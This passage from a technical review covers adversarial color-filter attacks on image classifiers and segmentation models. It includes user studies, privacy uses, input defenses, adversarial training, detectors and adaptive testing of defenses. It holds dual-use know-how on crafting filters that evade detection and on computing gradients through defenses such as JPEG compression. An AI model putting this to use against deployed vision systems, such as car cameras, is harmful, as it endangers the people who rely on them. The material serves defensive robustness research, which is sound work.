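
| | ReColorAdv | cAdv | ColorFool | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 55.7 | – | 74.0 | 68.0 |
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| AdvCF | 32.9 | 32.0 | 60.1 | – |
| ColorFool | 30.3 | 26.0 | – | 39.9 |

Workers preferred AdvCF to ColorFool 60.1% of the time, but to ReColorAdv only 32.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ReColorAdv did well because it limits color changes more tightly than brightness changes, which makes its images look like faded photos. AdvCF did better against cAdv when its colors suited the objects in the photo.

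These preferences are relative, since workers had to choose one of two attacked images and may have found both strange or both normal. The study also showed them the original, despite its assumption that people usually see an adversarial image by itself. The photos came from attacks on classifiers, so the study doesn't show how acceptable a filter made against a segmentation model would look.

#### The SCOOTER study

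Fazlija and colleagues asked people whether images had been modified. Participants first had to pass a color-blindness test and identify the modified photo in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 attacked photos, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six extra images served as attention checks.

| Color attack | Participants | Average for real photos | Average for attacked photos | Gap |
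|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

An attack counted as imperceptible only if a statistical test showed that its images scored within 0.2 points of real ones. None of the attacks passed, including three based on image-generating models. The gaps for the color attacks were about 10 to 14 times that limit, so Fazlija and colleagues had good reason to conclude that people easily notice these edits. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, because an attack would also fail if the study had too few participants.

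SCOOTER did not test AdvCF, but it and the AdvCF study both tested cAdv. Workers in the AdvCF study preferred cAdv to AdvCF 68% of the time, and SCOOTER's participants easily recognized cAdv images as modified. They would therefore probably recognize AdvCF images of similar strength too. The comparison is loose because SCOOTER's attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist noise, on photos that it classified with high confidence. Both conditions probably required stronger recoloring.

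A larger problem is that people can notice an edit without suspecting an attack. SCOOTER's instructions listed image filters as a kind of modification, and some of the practice photos had ordinary filters. A participant who correctly rated a harmless Instagram photo as modified would have no reason to distrust it. Participants also knew they were looking for edits, which people scrolling through photos normally aren't.

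So neither study measured suspicion. A better study would mix photos filtered to fool a segmentation model with photos given ordinary filters of similar strength, and ask people to report anything that seems wrong while they do their usual task. SCOOTER's statistical test would still work, with the ordinary filtered photos as the baseline instead of unedited ones.

Whether anyone would notice the filter would also depend on who sees the images. A doctor who looks at retina photos every day would probably notice an unusual tint, but nobody watches each frame from a car's camera.

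Software can also screen images. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It rated 89% to 95% of the color-attack images as modified and 96% of the real photos as real. They did not test whether it could tell an attack from an ordinary filter, which a photo-sharing service would need to do.

### Is a filter a realistic attack?

Filter attacks are worth taking seriously because edited photos are common. *Where to be wary* (2016) counted 27 filters on Instagram and took their popularity as a sign that people think filters improve photos. A photo-sharing service can hardly reject every edited image. Anyone who uploads a photo controls the file, so they can apply any curve to it without breaking into a system.

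An attacker may have little reason to use a filter, because anyone with access to a camera's processing or the software behind it has simpler options, such as replaying old video or changing the segmentation map directly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), based on security evaluations of deployed systems, makes the general point that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. An attacker outside the car also has simpler options, such as blinding the camera with light. Kühr and colleagues gave that attack a risk level of 4 because it needs only standard equipment and works from several meters away.

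*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks that others have presented as real-world cases. In some, success wouldn't have given the attacker what they wanted. Ordinary security measures could largely have prevented others, and some were academic demonstrations with no obvious real attacker.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes the claim that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Both papers are about computer networks, where attackers rarely have the model and can't change the data freely. By contrast, someone editing their own photo can change it freely and compute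 the gradients with a public segmentation model.

A filter attack is harder to notice than a blinded camera or a frozen video, because a filtered image still looks like the output of a working camera. This helps an attacker who wants the errors to go unnoticed for a long time, but not one who just wants to stop the car. Filter attacks are most plausible where people submit their own images and the software has no originals to compare them with.

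### Filtering one's own photos for privacy

The person best placed to filter a photo is often its owner, who may want to protect it from automatic analysis. *Where to be wary* describes tests of how ordinary Instagram filters affect software that estimates where a photo was taken. Zhao and colleagues tested the AdvCF filter on 600 photos from a privacy challenge, covering 60 kinds of scene that people might not want software to recognize. For at least 98% of the photos, the filter fooled the classifier used to create it. The researchers also suggest that photographers could use filters to lower the score that software gives their best pictures, so that platforms don't promote the pictures to people who might misuse them in advertising.

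Much of the recent work on protective filters concerns faces. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys methods that hide a person's identity from face recognition, using either faint noise or visible but natural-looking changes. It compares how well these methods work on unknown models and whether they survive a platform's processing. *AuraMask* (2026) presents a way to develop attractive filters for the same purpose.

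The AdvCF user study is more relevant to people who filter their own photos than to an attack. These people know what the originals look like and have to decide whether they are willing to share the filtered versions, which is close to what the study asked.

Protecting privacy with a filter is harder than carrying out a successful attack. An attacker can try many photos and needs only a few to work, whereas someone protecting their privacy needs the filter to work on every photo, against every model that might process it. AdvCF fooled unfamiliar ImageNet classifiers only 37% of the time on average. A platform can also switch to a new model years after a photo is uploaded, when the owner can no longer change the copies that others have saved.

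Someone might want to use a filter to stop a segmentation tool from cutting them out of a group photo. No one has tested AdvCF for this purpose, and its filters were less effective against segmentation models other than the ones used to make them, so a tool that uses a different model might still find the person.

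## Defending a model and testing the defense

The easiest defense is to process each image before the segmentation model receives it, which leaves the model unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tried this on classifiers with JPEG compression, resizing, grayscale conversion and median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighborhood. Compression and median filtering stopped noise attacks more often than color attacks, while grayscale conversion stopped color attacks more often.

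### Why gray conversion works where compression fails

The 2020 version of the study by Zhao and colleagues has exact figures for Inception-V3. The table gives the percentage of photos the model mislabeled after each kind of processing.

| Processing | No attack | I-FGSM noise | Color filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1 | 88.7 |
| JPEG, quality 70 (mild) | 5.1 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| JPEG, quality 30 (strong) | 9.0 | 25.7 | 46.8 |
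| Median, 3 by 3 pixels | 15.3 | 52.1 | 60.6 |
| Median, 5 by 5 pixels | 28.0 | 39.4 | 65.9 |
| Shrinking to 224 by 224 | 19.3 | 32.9 | 55.2 |
| Conversion to gray | 14.9 | 83.8 | 30.9 |

After mild compression, the noise still worked more often than the filter, and only strong compression reversed the order. The noise here was also faint, limited to 2 out of 255. The "no attack" column shows the errors each defense causes on its own. The larger median filter alone caused errors on 28.0% of photos, so most of the 39.4% under noise may come from the defense itself.

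JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely, and noise consists mostly of fine detail. A color curve changes large areas in the same way, and compression keeps those areas. With median filtering, the reason is exact. An AdvCF curve always rises, so it keeps the values in a neighborhood in the same order, and the middle value stays in the middle:

$$\mathrm{median}\big(F(x_1), \dots, F(x_9)\big) = F\big(\mathrm{median}(x_1, \dots, x_9)\big)$$

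Median filtering an attacked photo gives the same result as applying the color curve to a smoothed original, so the recoloring survives in full. But the attack's success rate fell from 88.7% to 60.6%, probably because the optimizer had fitted the curve to the sharp photo.

Gray conversion replaces the three channels with a weighted sum, usually $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$. Suppose a filter takes a gray pixel at 0.5 in every channel and moves red to 0.7 and blue to 0.3. The pixel turns orange, but its gray value is 0.54, close to the original 0.5. Noise mostly changes the brightness of individual pixels, so it remains after the conversion.

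Gray conversion stops protecting the model if the attacker expects it. A filter that raises all three channels to 0.7 leaves a gray value of 0.7. The conversion would also do little against an attack like ALA, which changes only lightness.

How much accuracy a segmentation model loses on gray images depends on whether the defender retrains it. The networks that Mütze and colleagues trained and tested on gray street scenes lost very little accuracy, but the plant-disease model, which was trained on color photos, lost more than a third of its mIoU on gray ones. A defender who wants to use gray images should therefore train on them too.

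None of these measurements shows how well an input defense protects a segmentation model against a color filter. In noise tests by Gu and colleagues, shrinking the attacked photos restored much of a PSPNet's accuracy, but it should help much less against a filter.

### A defense built around the traces of noise

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples...*, designed a defense specifically for segmentation. They split attacked images into spatial frequencies, which range from gradual changes across the picture to pixel-level detail. The adversarial noise left frequency patterns that depended on the network's architecture but were largely the same across photos and attacks.

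A Wiener filter, a standard tool for cleaning up signals, can weaken the affected frequencies. It multiplies each frequency $f$ by

$$G(f) = \frac{|X(f)|^2}{|X(f)|^2 + |N(f)|^2}$$

where $|X(f)|$ is the strength of the clean image at that frequency and $|N(f)|$ is the strength of the noise. Where the noise is weak, $G$ is close to 1 and the image passes unchanged. Where the noise is as strong as the image, $G$ is one half.

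A color curve probably leaves no pattern for this defense to find. Its changes have edges in the same places as the photo, so their strength at each frequency should be roughly proportional to the photo's. If $|N(f)|$ were 0.3 times $|X(f)|$ everywhere, $G$ would be 0.92 at every frequency, and the defense would slightly dim the whole picture but leave the false colors in place. This is an inference, since Kapoor and colleagues developed their defense for noise.

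### Training a classifier on adversarial filters

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. Each training step attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights $w$ to give the right answer on the attacked images:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\theta \; L\big(f_w(F_\theta(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the filter attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, whose photos measure only 32 by 32 pixels, because adversarial training on ImageNet was still an open problem. They ran AdvCF for 50 iterations per photo with $K = 64$ and $\epsilon = 8$. For comparison, they used a network trained against I-FGSM noise with a limit of 8 out of 255.

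The table gives the accuracy of the three networks, all classifiers, so it is not evidence of how well filter training would work for segmentation.

| Network | Original photos | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv | I-FGSM noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Noise training | 86.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 49.6% |
| Filter training | 87.2% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

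Filter training raised accuracy under AdvCF from 7.1% to 54.0%, while noise training raised it only to 16.5%. But the filter-trained network was as vulnerable to noise as the undefended one, and its accuracy on ordinary photos fell by more than 8 points.

Protection against one color attack doesn't guarantee protection against another. Filter training helped a lot against ColorFool but little against ReColorAdv, where noise training did better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ReColorAdv's more local changes. Noise training made the network more vulnerable to ColorFool than it was with no defense.

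The 54.0% also comes from an attack with the same settings as in training. When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings, the network did better against tighter parameter bounds and worse against curves with more pieces.

Filter training for segmentation would take a lot of compute. With 50 attack iterations per photo, each training step would need about 50 extra forward and backward passes through the model, on much larger images. Researchers who have trained segmentation models with color and brightness filters avoided most of this computation by taking only one attack step or by training a second network to choose the edit.

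### Filters that already train segmentation models

These methods aim to keep a model accurate under new conditions, such as another city or a different scanner, so their tests don't measure resistance to an attacker. Of existing methods, they are still the closest in design to filter training for segmentation.

#### AdvStyle: the mean and spread of each channel

AdvStyle, the six-number color edit by Zhong and colleagues, changes each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to raise the segmentation loss $L$:

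$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu^+ = \mu + \gamma\nabla_\mu L, \qquad \sigma^+ = \sigma + \gamma\nabla_\sigma L, \qquad x^+ = \sigma^+\bar{x} + \mu^+$$

The step size $\gamma$ is 3. The model then trains on the sum of its losses on $x$ and $x^+$. A single step worked about as well as several, so the method adds little computation to training.

Zhong and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ on scenes from the video game GTA V and tested it on real street photos from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. AdvStyle raised the average mIoU from 27.4% to 37.4% with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 31.5% to 37.3% with ResNet-101, and from 26.0% to 32.1% with the small MobileNetV2. Training on images with separate adversarial changes to each pixel raised the ResNet-50 average only to 34.0%.

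AdvStyle's edit is a straight line, $x^+ = (\sigma^+/\sigma)(x - \mu) + \mu^+$, while AdvCF bends a line whose ends stay fixed at 0 and 1. The only straight line with those fixed ends leaves the photo unchanged, so the methods have no other edit in common over the full range of intensities. An AdvCF curve can come close to an AdvStyle line if the photo has few very dark or very bright pixels, but training with AdvStyle does not include the sharp local bends that AdvCF can make.

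#### Bias fields for MRI

MRI scanners often produce images that are too bright on one side and too dark on the other, because the magnetic field is uneven. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, optimize this flaw. They multiply the scan by a smooth bias field $\Phi$:

$$x^+ = x \odot \Phi(c), \qquad |\Phi - 1| \leq 0.3$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel has its own multiplier, from 0.7 to 1.3. The settings $c$ are a 4 by 4 grid of control points, and the method interpolates smoothly between them. Unlike a color curve, it can change two pixels of the same intensity differently if they are far apart.

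The search takes one step to increase the difference between the model's predictions before and after the change. This difference includes both the class probabilities and the outlines of the predicted regions. The search doesn't need true labels, so it also works on scans that no doctor has outlined.

Chen and colleagues trained a U-Net, a common design for medical segmentation, to outline the heart muscle. With labeled scans from one patient, bias fields raised the Dice score from 0.560 to 0.650, while a method that adds adversarial noise reached 0.570. With three patients, the gain was smaller, from 0.796 to 0.826. When they trained only on healthy hearts, bias fields raised the score for patients who had had heart attacks from 0.805 to 0.847.

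#### A style network for Segment Anything

Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, train SAM2 with a second network that recolors each object separately. For each object $k$ and color channel, this style network predicts three numbers, $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$, which change the mean and standard deviation within the object's mask:

$$\mu_k^+ = \mu_k\Big(1 + \epsilon_\mu \tanh\frac{a_k}{2}\Big) + \epsilon \tanh b_k, \qquad \sigma_k^+ = \sigma_k\Big(1 + \epsilon_\sigma \tanh\frac{c_k}{2}\Big)$$

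The function $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, so the constants $\epsilon_\mu$, $\epsilon_\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ limit the change however large the predictions are. A graph network links objects that overlap, lie close together or look alike, and coordinates their new colors so that the lighting stays plausible. The background keeps its original colors.

The style network is trained at the same time as SAM2's mask decoder. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the style network, so one backward pass trains the decoder to lower the loss and the style network to raise it, without a separate search for each image. Another network warps the photo and its label mask together. The decoder also learns to output an uncertainty value for every pixel.

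Zhou and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on 23 others, giving the model three clicks per object. Their score is the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy. The original SAM2 scored 67.7 and the full method 81.6, but ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 79.7. The decoder with uncertainty but no adversarial changes reached 79.9, and adding the style network brought it to 80.7. Recoloring the whole image by one rule, which is closer to AdvCF, reached 80.2.

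#### How much the optimization adds

Random changes are a useful control because a model may benefit just from seeing more varied images. In the table, "ordinary training" includes each method's usual random edits.

| Method | Ordinary training | With a random change | With the optimized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvStyle, mIoU with ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| Bias fields, Dice after training on healthy hearts | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
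| SAM2 style network, average score | 79.9 | 80.8 (noise) | 80.7 |

Random styles account for more than half of AdvStyle's gain, and random bias fields for about two fifths of the gain in the heart study. For SAM2, random noise worked as well as the style network, although noise is a different kind of change from recoloring. The case for optimizing the training filter is therefore strongest for AdvStyle and weakest for SAM2. Optimized filters could have a larger advantage over random ones against an attacker, because random curves rarely come close to the harmful edits an optimizer finds, but none of the three studies tests this.

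### Training with painted textures or noise

Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation Networks*, replace textures so that the model has to rely more on shape. They divide each training photo into random cells and give each cell the style of a different painting. The style transfer works on the features $f$ of a pretrained network, where it gives the photo $c$ the mean and spread of the painting $s$:

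$$z = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c) - \mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))} + \mu(f(s))$$

A decoder turns $z$ back into an image. This resembles AdvStyle's formula, but changing deeper features alters brushwork and texture as well as color. The method optimizes nothing against the segmentation model and generates all the painted images before training begins.

Hamscher and colleagues measured robustness as the average mIoU under changes such as noise, blur and lower contrast, divided by the mIoU on the original photos. On Cityscapes, this ratio rose from 27% to 54% for DeepLabV3+ with 16 cells per photo, and from 33% to 58% for SegFormer with four. All the models lost some accuracy on ordinary photos, but the loss was small when at most half the cells had a painted style. Rare classes generally lost the most.

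Models trained on painted images also kept more of their accuracy under adversarial noise, with relative improvements of up to 58% for untargeted attacks. However, the tests used FGSM, which takes only one step, and a stronger attack could remove much of that advantage. Training on painted images may also help against color filters, since a color curve leaves most shapes intact, but the study did not test an optimized color attack.

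Other researchers train segmentation models directly against noise. Croce and colleagues found that earlier attempts had produced models with little or no robustness. They start from a classifier already trained to resist noise and turn it into a segmentation model, which cuts training time by up to a factor of six. EroSeg uses its own attack to make the training images.

No results are known for either approach against filters. The CIFAR-10 table suggests that noise training would give some protection against AdvCF, but much less than filter training. Even against noise, protection weakens at higher limits, as it did for the adversarially trained UPerNet in tests by Matyasko and colleagues.

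### Detecting an attacked image

A detector is meant to flag unreliable segmentation maps without changing them. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Xiao, Deng and colleagues proposed a test designed for segmentation. It cuts random pairs of overlapping patches from an image, segments each patch separately, and compares the labels in the overlap. The labels mostly agree on ordinary images but often disagree on images with adversarial noise, because the noise relies on surroundings that differ between the two patches.

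The method detected nearly all the noise attacks, including some by attackers who knew about the detector. Random patch positions make it hard to find noise that causes the same error in every patch.

A color filter might pass this test more easily. Cropping a filtered photo gives the same pixels as filtering a cropped one, so both patches contain the same false colors. If those colors make a bus look like background to the model, the two predictions can agree on the wrong label. They may still disagree if the filter's effect depends on the full scene. Xiao and colleagues tested noise, so it is unknown whether filters would pass.

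Another method uses the model's uncertainty. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* measures the entropy of the class probabilities at each pixel $a$:

$$E_a = -\sum_{i} p_{a,i}\log p_{a,i}$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. The detector combines these values over the image and checks whether they look like those of ordinary photos. The segmentation model does not need to be changed. The paper covers many attacks, but not color filters.

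A model's uncertainty estimates can become unreliable when images look unfamiliar. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the decoder without adversarial training scored 86.9 on a measure of how well uncertainty matched errors in familiar images. On 23 new datasets, it scored 55.4 and the full method scored 63.7, while random uncertainty would score about 50. A strongly recolored photo is also unfamiliar, so a detector that relies on uncertainty may miss confident errors or flag a correct map.

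False alarms would be a serious problem for a photo service. Suppose 100 of a million edited photos are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless edits would catch 95 attacks and flag about 50,000 harmless photos. Any test of a filter detector therefore needs to include harmless photos edited with ordinary filters about as strong as the attacks, as well as unedited photos.

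### Testing the defended model

The input-processing results above come from attackers who didn't know about the defense. Zhao and colleagues note that such defenses offer little protection once the attacker adapts. A fair test has to optimize the filter against the whole system:

$$\max_\theta \; L\big(S(D(F_\theta(x))),\, y\big) - \beta\, d\big(F_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the input processing, $S$ is the segmentation model, and $d$ is the detector's alarm score. The weight $\beta$ sets how much priority the attack gives to avoiding an alarm, and is zero if there is no detector. The tester should try several values of $\beta$, because a filter that does great damage but always triggers the alarm is not a successful attack.

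#### Getting the gradient through the defense

Gray conversion is a weighted sum, so its gradient is simple. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The optimizer then gets no direction, so the defense can look strong even if it is weak. A common remedy is to compute the output with real compression but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If the defense resizes images at random, the tester should average the gradient over several random sizes at each iteration.

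An easy check is to apply the filters made on the undefended model to the defended one. A direct attack on the defended model should do at least as much damage. If it does less, the tester should keep the more damaging images and look for a fault in the optimization.

A direct attack on an adversarially trained model uses new filters made with the model's final weights. Filters made on an undefended copy show only whether the attack transfers, and the model may resist those filters while remaining vulnerable to others.

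#### Changing the filter and the loss

The test should include settings the model didn't meet in training. For a model trained at $K = 64$ and $\epsilon = 8$, a reasonable grid combines 16, 64 and 128 pieces with bounds of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Doubling the number of pieces can't weaken the strongest possible attack, because two neighboring pieces with equal settings reproduce the original piece. If the measured damage falls from 64 to 128 pieces, the search needs more iterations or a different step size.

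Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on supposedly robust segmentation models and found that most of the models were far more sensitive to noise than they had appeared in weaker tests. A thorough search matters because a single attack can miss a model's main weakness.

Too few iterations can also hide a weakness, as they did for the PSPNet that Gu and colleagues attacked. A filter test should therefore run until the damage levels off, start from several random settings as well as the unedited photo, and try both plain cross-entropy and losses that give less weight to pixels that are already wrong. It should also include a noise attack and at least one other color attack, since filter training on CIFAR-10 left the network almost defenseless against both noise and ReColorAdv.

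#### Reporting accuracy with and without an attack

A defense can improve the ratio of mIoU under attack to mIoU on ordinary photos by making the model worse on ordinary photos. Suppose an attack lowers an undefended model's mIoU from 75% to 50%, and a defended model's from 60% to 45%. The ratio is higher for the defended model (75% instead of 67%), but that model is less accurate both with and without the attack. Reporting both mIoU values makes this visible.

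The IoU of each class matters here too, because a defense can raise the average by protecting roads and buildings while pedestrians still disappear from the output. For a detector, the tester also needs the share of harmless photos it flags and the mIoU on the attacked photos it lets through.
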